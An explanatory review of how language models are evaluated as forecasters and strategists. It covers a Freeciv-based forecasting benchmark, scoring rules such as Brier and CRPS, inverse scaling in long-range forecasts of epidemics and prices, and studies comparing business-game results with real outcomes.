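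One question is whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Komi founded its 19 cities in 60 turns, and at that pace it would have 76 by turn 240. But it will probably run out of good land long before then, and it could lose cities in a war. In a companion study of the same benchmark, Merrill and colleagues found that the number of cities declined in at least 35% of cases. A forecaster who weighs all this might say 70%. If Komi has 22 cities at turn 240, her Brier score is 0.49.

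A matching question asks for a quantile forecast of the number of cities. The yes-or-no version treats 26 cities and 60 cities as the same outcome, so it can't penalise a forecaster who expects far too many.

The benchmark also asks about turn 60, the moment the world report describes. These questions check whether the forecaster can read the report:

| Type of question | About turn 60 | About turns 90 to 270 |
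|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 562 | 4,655 |
| Number | 165 | 2,310 |

Lee and colleagues concentrate on nine models for which they have complete results. All nine did very well on the reading checks, with Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranging from 0.0002 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 0.032 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and most reported the numbers almost perfectly. Their errors about later turns are therefore unlikely to come from misreading the tables. The checks are easy, though, since a model can find Komi's 19 cities in a table without noticing that the richest civilisation has nowhere left to live.

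All these questions come from only 11 games, so they contain less information than their number suggests. If Komi collapses at turn 100, that one event settles dozens of questions about its cities, gold and territory over the next 170 turns. The formula for repeated answers from the same language model applies here too. Each game supplies about 423 yes-or-no forecasting questions. If a forecaster's errors on questions from the same game had a correlation of just 0.05, those questions would be worth

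423 ÷ (1 + 422 × 0.05) ≈ 19

independent ones, or about 210 across the 11 games. Comparisons between models suffer less from this, because every model faces the same lucky and unlucky games.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

The nine models' average Brier scores on the forecasting questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the best model was only slightly better than that and the worst was clearly worse. The average score across the nine models was 0.205 at turn 90, peaked at 0.287 at turn 210 (the fifth horizon), and was 0.264 at turn 270.

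The game's unpredictability alone can't explain an average above 0.25. Even if every event were a coin toss, a forecaster could score 0.25 by always answering 50%. A higher score means that the stated probabilities were too extreme or on the wrong side of 50%, or that unlikely events happened in the 11 games.

A score like this doesn't mean that the models knew nothing. Suppose a forecaster always says either 10% or 90%, and the more likely outcome in her view happens 65% of the time. Her average score is

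0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29.

If she had said 35% and 65% instead, she would have scored 0.23 with the same knowledge of the game. Her original forecasts are still useful for telling which outcome is more likely, but anyone who relied on those probabilities to decide how much to risk would do badly.

Always saying 50% is also a weak standard. If some type of event happens in 20% of cases, a forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16 on it without looking at any world report. Li and colleagues use this harder standard in their Freeciv benchmark, where they tell the models how often each type of event usually happens. Ten of their eleven models, which include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, improved on the reference forecasts in the main setting. The best, Kimi K3, improved the Brier score by 0.025, compared with an estimated noise ceiling of 0.108. Newer models therefore seem to improve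 only slightly on the usual frequencies.

The average score gets worse until turn 210 and then improves, even though a more distant future should be harder to predict. The later improvement may be because some questions become easier once a game has been decided. A civilisation that is struggling at turn 210 may or may not recover, but by turn 270 it may well be gone. With so few games, the pattern could also be due to chance.

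The ranking of the models has another weakness. According to Merrill and colleagues, the Claude models and GPT-5.1 answered without extended reasoning, while several other models used it. If this also applies to the yes-or-no questions, the model with the best of the nine scores didn't use extended reasoning, and it might have scored better or worse with it. The table of results is therefore a poor guide to which company's model is the best forecaster.

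### Agreement with scores on real events

The same institute runs *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that asks about real events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Lee and colleagues compared models' scores in the game with their scores on the database questions.

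They used *Spearman's rank correlation*, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

For example, if two benchmarks rank four models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. ρ is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

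The table also gives the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability. A positive number means that models with higher scores on the index also tended to do better on the game's yes-or-no questions.

| Turn | Real-world ForecastBench (30 models) | Epoch Capabilities Index (31 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 120 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
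| 180 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 210 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 240 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 270 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The agreement is strongest at turn 90 and weakest at turn 210, when the models' forecasts were also worst. If a few games developed unexpectedly around then, sensible forecasts would have scored badly and the models' ranking would have been partly due to chance. That would also explain why the agreement recovers later.

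These correlations are imprecise. Even with 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.43 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, and these models aren't independent. Merrill and colleagues point out that two of the Mistral entries are the same model under different names, and some of xAI's Grok entries differ only in whether reasoning is switched on. They count only 16 separate lines of models among the 28 in their own main analysis, most of which are also in this comparison.

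The real questions in this comparison also resemble the game's. Both are mostly about a recorded quantity, such as whether a treasury or a share price will be higher on a later date. Lee and colleagues left out the prediction-market questions, which are closer to what a strategist would ask. The game scores correlate about as strongly with general capability as with real forecasting, so the correlations alone can't show that the game measures a distinct skill.

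### Ten human participants

Lee and colleagues also gave 24 of the numerical questions to ten members of the public. The questions were about cities, technologies and gold in two worlds. For each question, participants divided 100% probability among five ranges of possible answers.

The researchers scored the forecasts with CRPS, where lower is better, and divided each score by a fixed amount for its quantity (40 cities, 60 technologies or 2,000 gold) so that scores could be averaged across questions. The average individual scored 0.171. Pooling everyone's forecasts gave 0.154, which was no better than the 0.152 from a uniform guess, which puts 20% on each range and can be made without reading the world reports.

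Under this score, as under the Brier score, the average of several forecasts can never do worse than the forecasters do on average, so the improvement from pooling isn't evidence of a wise crowd. If one person says 20% and another says 80%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. Their pooled forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Pooling helped even though the two people disagreed, and neither needed to know anything about the event.

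The result is little evidence of how well people can forecast the game. Ten participants is very few, the two worlds could easily be unusual, and reading hundreds of lines of tables is tedious. Lee and colleagues treat the pilot as a check that people can do the task at all, and want a larger study. A fair comparison would also require people and models to answer in the same format. The five ranges limited how wrong a participant could be, while a model could forecast any amount, even a treasury of a million gold.

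The models' results are harder to interpret without a good human comparison. If experienced Freeciv players scored 0.15 on the yes-or-no questions, the models' scores of 0.22 to 0.31 would be poor. If experienced players also scored about 0.25, the questions might be very hard to answer from a world report.

### What the intervention pilots compare

Lee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of forecast. The first uses only the world report. The second is conditional on something that happens naturally in the game, such as Komi becoming a republic by itself. The third is about an intervention, such as someone changing Komi's government, and for this the researchers edit the saved game to make Komi a republic.

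The last two kinds of question can have different answers. In Freeciv, a civilisation must discover a technology before becoming a republic, so those that become republics early may tend to be more advanced. They might grow faster for that reason, even if the form of government made no difference. An edit gives a less advanced civilisation the same government without the other advantages. Lee and colleagues haven't yet released questions of the second kind, which would require counting how often things happen together across a large collection of games.

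ForecastBench-Sim tested two edits, changing a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models showed a positive *intervention gain* on both. The gains averaged between 0.029 and 0.057 for the change of government and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. In a separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't one of the nine, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when it described the real change of government. It seems strange that the nine models benefited from being told about the edit while Claude Opus 4.5 got so much worse.

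The two results may measure different things. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that Komi will have more than 500 gold at turn 120, and raises this to 40% when told that Komi will become a republic. Komi doesn't have that much gold at turn 120 in the original game, but it does in the edited game.

| Forecast | Game used for scoring | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, not told of the edit | Original (no) | 0.04 |
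| 20%, not told of the edit | Edited (yes) | 0.64 |
| 40%, told of the edit | Edited (yes) | 0.36 |

The intervention gain compares the last two rows, which both score a forecast against the outcome of the edited game. Taking the edit into account improves the model's score by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The score is much worse in the last row (0.36) than in the first (0.04), but the outcome differs between those rows as well as the forecast, so comparing them can't separate how sensibly the model reacted from how hard the edited game was to predict.

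Lee and colleagues don't state which game they used to score Opus 4.5's ordinary forecasts. If it was the original game, the rise from 0.169 to 0.360 is compatible with a positive gain. If it was the edited game, telling the model about the edit made its forecasts worse by 0.19, which would be a serious failure. Publishing the ordinary forecasts' scores against both games would show which is the case. Either way, a score of 0.360 is much worse than the score from always forecasting 50%.

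A positive gain isn't strong evidence that a model understands causes either. Overconfident forecasters can gain just by becoming more cautious. A forecaster who says 10% or 90% and is right 65% of the time scores 0.29. If hearing about an edit leads her to say 25% or 75% instead, she improves her score to 0.24 even if the edit has no effect. That gain of about 0.05 is as large as most of the gains in the pilots. The test with an empty condition suggests that conditional wording alone didn't have this effect on Opus 4.5, but a real change might, and the researchers report this test for only one model. When the edit is extra gold, a model could also improve its forecasts of the treasury by simply adding 500.

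Most models did badly on Li and colleagues' stricter measure, which scores the predicted effect of an edit instead of the forecast itself. Suppose a model expects Komi to have 300 gold, or 800 if it becomes a republic. Komi actually has 600 gold in an unedited rerun and 700 in the edited game, where it becomes a republic. Knowing about the edit reduces the forecast's error from 400 gold to 100, so the model has a large gain in Lee and colleagues' sense. But it predicted an effect of 500 gold when the real effect was 100. Its error about the effect is therefore 400, while a prediction of no effect would have been off by only 100. The model gained because its ordinary forecast was too low and its overestimate of the edit's effect happened to correct this.

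To decide whether to take an action, such as changing Komi's government, a strategist usually needs to know how much difference it would make. She can't learn this from a forecast that is accurate for the wrong reason.

As in ACCESS, chance makes effects hard to measure in a single pair of games. Li and colleagues estimate that the noise ceiling on their measure of effect size is only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect.

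### Scoring against many reruns

Lee and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against many reruns of a game, which would reduce the role of chance. Suppose Komi has more than 25 cities at turn 240 in 60 of 100 reruns, and that one forecaster gave this a 60% chance and another gave it 90%. The last column shows the squared gap between each forecast and the 60% frequency.

| Forecast | Single game, yes | Single game, no | Frequency over 100 games |
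|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

With a single game, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score 60% of the time. The better forecaster would get the better total score over many questions, but the difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 40 independent questions like this one. Scoring against the frequency shows the difference on one question. With 100 reruns, the frequency has an error of about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with a gap of 30 points.

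This would also help explain the models' poor scores at turn 210. If the frequencies for those questions were mostly close to 50%, the future was hard to predict and the models should have been less confident. If they were mostly close to 0% or 100%, the models missed strong patterns. For interventions, rerunning both the original and the edited game many times would show the average effect of the edit, which the grain example in FOCUS requires.

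Reruns would not add new starting positions, so a benchmark with 11 games would still depend heavily on those 11. The frequency across reruns would also be impossible to predict exactly from the world report, because the saved game contains things the report leaves out, such as the computer players' attitudes to each other. If Komi's neighbour is secretly hostile, Komi might reach 26 cities in 30% of reruns, and if the neighbour is friendly, in 90%. A forecaster who thinks both equally likely should say 60%. Her forecast would be 30 points from the frequency in either case, even though it was the best one possible from the report.

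Lee and colleagues also propose showing forecasters a new world report at several points in the game, to test whether they revise their forecasts sensibly. This would combine the main strength of the written case files with evidence that nobody had to invent by hand.

A more basic limitation is that the computer players follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Li and colleagues found that Freeciv's standard players rarely made peace once at war, and that several of their supposed personality traits had little or no effect on what they did. They had to modify the game before questions about the players' character were worth asking. The programs also don't respond to being forecast, whereas a human ruler who knew that a rival was trying to predict her might hide an army or bluff about a treaty.

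## Simulated epidemics in which more capable models forecast worse

In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported that more capable models made worse numerical forecasts of the distant future in Freeciv games, a pattern known as *inverse scaling*. This result was more surprising than the one from the yes-or-no questions. They used simulated epidemics to look for the cause, then checked whether the pattern also appears in real data.

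### Opposite verdicts on the same games

The researchers correlated 28 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the quality of their forecasts, so a positive number means that more capable models forecast better. For numerical forecasts scored with CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 at turn 90 but −0.42 at turn 270. For yes-or-no questions about the same games, it was +0.45.

The two sets of questions differ, so the researchers also turned the numerical forecasts into yes-or-no ones. They used the median outcome as a threshold and calculated from each forecast the probability of a higher outcome. On quantities that often collapse, the correlation was +0.50 when they scored these probabilities with the Brier score and −0.51 when they scored the original forecasts with CRPS, so the scoring rule alone reversed the result for the same forecasts.

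A civilisation's treasury, territory, population and number of cities often collapse. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. At turn 270, all four quantities had negative correlations, while the number of technologies, which can't fall, and the overall score had positive ones. The evidence is strongest for treasuries. The correlation across the other three was −0.26, which could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the main result runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and it accounts only for the choice of models, not for the small number of games.

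### How one forecast can do well at a threshold and badly on CRPS

Suppose a civilisation's treasury has been growing faster and faster and now holds 300 gold. Two forecasters predict how much it will hold on turn 270:

| Forecaster | 10% value | 25% value | 50% value | 75% value | 90% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Bold | 100 | 400 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

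A war then drains the treasury, which ends at 600 gold. If the question was whether it would hold more than 400, the cautious forecaster said 50% and the bold one said 75%. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.06, so the bold forecaster did better.

CRPS gives the opposite result because it also penalises the bold forecaster for expecting thousands of gold. The pinball losses on her five values are 50, 50, 450, 850 and 940. Doubling their average gives an approximate CRPS of 936, compared with 126 for the cautious forecaster.

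Merrill and colleagues similarly found that more capable models gave higher 90% values, while their 10% values were about as accurate as those of weaker models. When the researchers scored the 90% values alone, the correlation between score and capability fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270.

On the four quantities that often collapse, only 61% of outcomes at turn 270 fell below the models' 90% values, so those values were too low more often than they should have been. More capable models came closer to 90%, so they were better calibrated by this measure. Their CRPS was still worse because some of their 90% values were far too high.

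### Epidemics and straight lines

A strategy game is too complicated to show what causes this pattern, so the researchers tried something simpler. The *SIR model*, a standard model of epidemics, divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Each day,

new infections = β × S × I ÷ N

new recoveries = γ × I

where β is how easily the disease spreads and γ is how fast people recover. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow by a nearly constant percentage. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.15, they grow by about 15% a day. Growth slows as fewer susceptible people remain, and eventually the epidemic shrinks.

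The researchers generated 50 epidemics with random settings in populations of 100,000 to one million. Between day 70 and day 149 of each epidemic, a public-health intervention reduced β by 30% to 70%. The models saw the first 60 days as a list of numbers, with no indication of what the numbers measured, and made forecasts up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62.

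Extrapolation can produce enormous errors here. If infections grew by 15% a day for another 210 days, they would multiply by more than five trillion.

As a control, the researchers generated series that grew linearly and had similar crashes. The correlation was +0.61, and +0.70 in another set where the series never recovered from the crash. One of the study's appendices reports no correlation at any horizon for the control, which conflicts with these figures, but neither version shows a reversal.

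Crashes alone therefore don't make capable models do worse. But the control also limits how wrong a forecast can be, because extending a straight line for 210 days gives a moderate error at most. Capable models might be just as unlikely to forecast a break in a straight line but make much smaller errors when one occurs.

### Two sizes of Llama, with and without further training

The models in the main comparison differ in many ways besides capability. For a more controlled test, Merrill and colleagues used four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. Two had 70 billion parameters and two had 405 billion. At each size, one was a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and the other had received further training to follow instructions. Each version continued 100 new epidemic series ten times. The table shows the results 210 days ahead:

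| Parameters | Median CRPS, base model | Median CRPS, further training | Epidemics where further training made CRPS at least ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger size and further training each made the long-range forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. The differences were small at 16 days ahead. On straight-line series without crashes, all four versions had a median CRPS between 5 and 7.

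Meta's further training combines several things, including instruction following and safety training, so the experiment can't show which of them made the forecasts worse. The models also had a different task, which was to continue a list of numbers instead of stating quantiles.

### Outbreaks, house prices and inflation

The researchers then gave the models real data, again as unlabelled numbers:

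| Data | Number of series | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | 19 cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices during hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state-seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Recent influenza | 50 region-seasons | Pooled | +0.14 |

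The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had collapsed in them, so these results can't show how often models would fail this way in practice. By contrast, the measles data cover the years before the vaccine and include every season in every state that had enough records and a peak of more than about 50 cases. More capable models did better two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64, but the advantage disappeared by eight weeks and then reversed.

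Influenza is a useful comparison because it also spreads through a population but grows less explosively than measles. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified that the reversal required accelerating growth whose trend might break. The lack of a reversal for influenza fits this explanation but isn't strong support for it. With only 27 models, a correlation of +0.14 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to +0.5. The correlation was +0.22 for a set of older influenza epidemics, but only seven models were tested on them.

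### Telling the models what the numbers were

A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" weakened the reversal for house prices but didn't remove it for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the data had more varied effects. For COVID-19, giving the country and start date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the data also removed the reversal for house prices and weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics, but it made no difference for hyperinflation.

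The COVID-19 result may be partly due to memorization. A model that can identify the country and date could reproduce what happened there from its training data, and more capable models have probably memorized more of that data.

A second measles test avoids this problem. The researchers told the models only that the numbers tracked a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, state or year. Among 23 models, the correlation weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

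Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result, because four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked what was happening in each country at the time. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

### Who decides how often growth collapses

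Whether a bold forecast is a mistake depends on how often growth continues. In the treasury example, suppose there is no war and the treasury reaches 6,000 gold. The approximate CRPS for each forecaster is then:

| Final treasury | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 600 gold | 126 | 936 |
| 6,000 gold | 5,326 | 2,456 |

If these are the only two possible outcomes, the bold forecaster scores better on average when growth continues in more than 22% of cases. Whoever builds the test chooses how often growth continues, and so can choose which forecaster scores better.

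In the simulated epidemics, exponential growth always stops before the end. The models weren't told this, and they scored worse if they allowed for continued growth. The researchers didn't test series in which growth accelerates without breaking. They argue that such a test would add nothing if more capable models forecast worse only when growth both accelerates and breaks. But it would show whether the tendency to allow for continued growth helps these models when growth does continue. If it does, the epidemics are evidence that more capable models extrapolate more strongly, which makes forecasts worse only where growth usually ends.

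This objection is weaker at the longest horizons. Almost nothing grows by 15% a day for 210 days, so even without being told how often epidemics end, a sensible forecaster would doubt that the growth could last.

Some of the series probably also contained signs of the coming peak. With mid-range values for all the published settings, daily growth in new infections slows from about 26% to 17% by day 60, the last day of data given to the models. New infections then peak on day 66, before the earliest possible intervention. A forecaster who noticed the slowdown could have predicted a peak without knowing how the builder had designed the test.

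The measles data only partly address the objection. The epidemics were real, and the researchers didn't select seasons for their severity. But every series starts near the late-summer low and continues through the peak and decline, so cases always fall in the end. An epidemiologist would expect this from the season alone, but a model given unlabelled numbers doesn't have that information. Telling the models that the numbers described a disease nearly eliminated the reversal at 20 weeks, which suggests that missing background information caused much of the problem at that horizon. In real use, a forecaster would normally have this information. The hyperinflation forecasts are better evidence that models can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it, but they cover only 12 episodes, all chosen because the growth trend had broken.

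### A few enormous errors

At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the models' 90% values, so most forecasts were too low. Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to routine seasons in which capable models set their 90% values too high, but on average across the models, that can have happened in only about a fifth of forecasts.

This minority could decide the ranking partly because the errors were so large. Some of the more capable models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, probably because of a few absurd forecasts, while three mid-ranking Mistral models averaged only about 400. The result also depends heavily on the Mistral models. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks was −0.20, which could easily be chance.

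The researchers also scored the measles forecasts at nine thresholds, and more capable models did better at every one. Only a tenth of outcomes exceeded the highest threshold. CRPS covers every threshold, so the reversal must come mainly from thresholds above the highest of these nine. The researchers recommend including high thresholds when using yes-or-no questions, but the problem didn't show up here even at the highest one they tried.

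In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show that CRPS on untransformed case counts penalises overestimates of growth more than equal underestimates. Suppose two single-number forecasts misjudge the weekly growth rate by 5 percentage points for 20 weeks, one too high and the other too low. The low forecast's error in the case count will be about 37% as large as the high forecast's.

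Bosse and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale as well, where equal errors in the growth rate get equal penalties. When they did this with real COVID-19 forecasts, the rankings of the forecasting systems changed. Missing a downturn mattered less, and missing the start of a rise mattered more. On this scale, the bold forecaster's CRPS in the treasury example is about twice the cautious forecaster's, down from more than seven times. A logarithmic score might also weaken or remove the reversal for measles.

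Merrill and colleagues reply that very large overestimates are the failure the study is about, so the analysis shouldn't correct for them. This is reasonable when the harm from an error grows with the number of cases, as it does for a hospital that prepares too many beds. But an official would probably ignore a forecast of more patients than the state has people, whereas a more plausible forecast that was three times too high might mislead them.

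### Reasoning settings and newer models

For the simulated epidemics and the real data, the researchers set nearly all the models to use as little reasoning as possible. This might have led the models to extrapolate without considering whether growth could last. In the game, where models used their default settings, the reversal was no weaker among the 11 models that reasoned. Their correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, though this is only a rough estimate because it comes from so few models.

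The researchers also repeated a smaller measles test with extended reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The correlation across all the models changed by at most 0.03 at 16 and 20 weeks. This test used named data, for which the reversal was already weak, and the researchers did not run a similar test on the simulated epidemics.

The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The study doesn't appear to have been repeated directly with the models released since. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who also asked for five quantiles in their numerical Freeciv questions. They tested eleven models, most of them newer, with reasoning switched on, and scored each model's forecasts against a simple extrapolation of the trend. More capable models generally did better. In the published results, the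 rank correlation between this forecasting score and a general-capability index is about +0.84.

However, that score is less sensitive to huge overestimates, because Li and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for treasuries and populations and limit how much any one game can lower a model's score. The newer models may have stopped making such errors, or they may still make them with little effect on their scores.

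Newer models also do better on ordinary numerical questions about real events. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and requested ranges that should contain the answer 90% of the time. Ranges from newer generations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models contained the answer more often than those from their predecessors, although even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 79.1%. The questions weren't selected for accelerating growth, so newer models could still do worse on that kind of data. Testing them on series where growth sometimes continues, and scoring them on both ordinary and logarithmic scales, would show more directly whether the problem remains.

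## Success in simulated businesses and in real ones

Doing well in an invented world doesn't guarantee doing well in the real one. Researchers have some direct evidence on this in business, because both people and language models have run simulated companies and also faced related tasks outside the simulation.

### Tailorshop and the role of intelligence

Psychologists who study how people manage complicated systems use small simulations called *microworlds*. In Tailorshop, which German researchers have used since around 1980, the player runs a shirt factory for 12 simulated months. Each month she sets the shirt price, wages, spending on advertising and machine maintenance, and so on, then sees the results. About two dozen quantities affect one another through equations that she never sees. For example, cutting maintenance saves money at first, but the machines produce fewer shirts in later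 months.

Researchers usually score players by the company's final value or by the number of months in which its value rose. These measures can give different results. A company that grows for ten months and loses everything in the last two scores well on months of growth but terribly on final value.

A microworld score can predict job performance without measuring anything beyond intelligence. Suppose microworld scores have a correlation of 0.5 with an intelligence test, and the intelligence test has a correlation of 0.4 with job performance. Intelligence alone would then produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 between microworld scores and job performance. If that were the only link between them, an employer who already had the intelligence scores could not improve predictions by adding the microworld scores.

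Early studies found little relation between Tailorshop scores and intelligence, partly because a single game gives an unreliable score. Later work found a moderate relation. Some studies also reported that adding microworld scores to an intelligence test improved predictions of supervisors' ratings or school grades, though usually not by much.

### Business-school games and later careers

Business schools use more elaborate games, and a few researchers have followed the players into their careers. *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1983) studied 142 final-year business students. Each ran a simulated company alone, competing against seven others over ten weekly rounds. Five years after graduation, 82 of them reported their salaries, promotions and job satisfaction.

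The table compares the game with two other predictors: grades in the student's main subject and scores on the ACT, a US college admissions test. A positive correlation means students who did better on the predictor also tended to do better later.

| Predictor | Salary | Salary growth | Promotions | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the game | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Grades in main subject | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
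| ACT score | 0.14 | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

The game predicted salary about as well as grades did, which is impressive for an exercise that took up about half of one course. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak. If game scores and salaries both follow a normal distribution, a student who scored in the top half of the game has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for salary. With only 82 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.44.

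Good students also tended to do well in the game, so the two predictors overlap. Game earnings had a correlation of 0.44 with grades in the main subject. A standard formula gives the correlation between game earnings and salary among students with equal grades:

(0.25 − 0.44 × 0.25) ÷ √((1 − 0.44²)(1 − 0.25²)) ≈ 0.16.

In a sample of this size, 0.16 could easily be due to chance. Wolfe and Roberts reached a more favourable conclusion with a statistical model that also included ACT English scores. Game earnings still contributed significantly in that model, and they report that the three predictors together explained 38% of the variation in salary. This is hard to reconcile with their own correlations, which imply that grades and game earnings together would explain only about 9% and show almost no relation between English scores and salary. They also don't report how closely game results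 matched ACT scores, which would be the most direct check on whether the game measured more than general ability.

An earlier study of about 100 graduates, by Norris and Snyder, found no relation between game results and careers. Its participants had played a simpler game in teams, which makes an individual's skill harder to detect. If a team's result depends on the average skill of four people whose skills are uncorrelated, each person's skill has a correlation of 0.5 with that average. A true correlation of 0.25 between individual results and salary would then shrink to about 0.13, which would probably be too small to detect in a study of this size.

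In *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games*, Wolfe and Roberts (1992) had 159 students play a business game in teams and then rank their teammates on qualities such as leadership and influence over decisions. They followed 142 of the students for five years. A student's average ranking correlated 0.32 with later promotions and 0.22 with income, but none of the rankings predicted job satisfaction.

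These rankings record students' opinions of their teammates, not game scores. One question asked how successful each teammate's career would be, and students could have answered it from what they already knew of the person. The study suggests that working together for a term lets people form useful opinions of their colleagues, but it doesn't show that the students whose simulated companies made the most money went on to have more successful careers.

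### A battery company run by language models

Business games also let researchers compare models with people on the same task. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that many business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established technology and the rest from a new one, the supercapacitor. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two technologies.

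Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the established batteries. Supercapacitors need several years of research before many customers want them, but then sales can grow very quickly. A player who ignores them can make good profits for years and still end up with a shrinking company. One who invests too much too early runs out of money. Large losses or badly wrong sales forecasts can get the player fired.

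Teaching notes for the game are public, so a model might have memorized how to win. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, technologies and markets and rewrote the introduction. As a check, they asked six models to explain how to win the game. Four gave detailed descriptions when the prompt used the game's real name, but none gave useful advice when it used the invented one.

Each game's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors. The researchers compared the models with the first attempts of 249 Master of Business Administration (MBA) students. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score of any model, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the student average. Several models that generally do better on other benchmarks, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below that average. They made large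 profits from the established batteries but sold few supercapacitors, and in many games they were fired early. GPT-5's stated reasons for one decision to stop supercapacitor research were the long delay and the poor fit with what customers currently wanted.

Whether this was bad strategy depends on the goal, and the instructions didn't state one. Two companies with invented scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, show how much the weights matter:

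| Company | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Equal weights | 70% on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Balanced | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Allen and McDonald tested part of this explanation by telling the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the best models had done with the original instructions, so misunderstanding the goal was not their only problem. With the new instructions, o3-mini and similar models did much worse, because they spent too much on supercapacitors and got fired. In an easier version of the simulation where nobody could be fired, GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits but neglected the new technology.

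In the simulation, a well-timed investment in supercapacitors also always pays off, because the game has no random element and the same decisions always produce the same results. In the real world, many new technologies never find a large market. A manager who refused to bet on any of them would miss some great opportunities but avoid many failures, whereas the game includes only a new technology that succeeds. The simulated epidemics had a similar limitation, since growth always stopped.

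The students had an advantage here. Their course covered how new technologies disrupt established companies, which may have led them to expect this situation. They also played at home, and the researchers can't rule out that some of the later students used AI. Allen and McDonald treat the student average as context and rely mainly on comparisons between models.

### Forecasts about real ventures

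Csaszar and colleagues had this study in mind when they objected that simulations have known payoffs, and they cite it as the closest previous work to their own. Only the designers of Back Bay Battery know its payoffs, so players still face uncertainty. But the game contains only the causes its designers thought to include, while a real product can also fail because of an unknown rival or a change in fashion.

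Csaszar and colleagues' crowdfunding tournament tests judgement under that kind of uncertainty. Its 30 projects were technology ventures raising money on the website Kickstarter in late 2025, and all had started after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected all the forecasts within three days, while fundraising was still open, and published them before the results were known. The projects went on to raise between $10 and $481,926.

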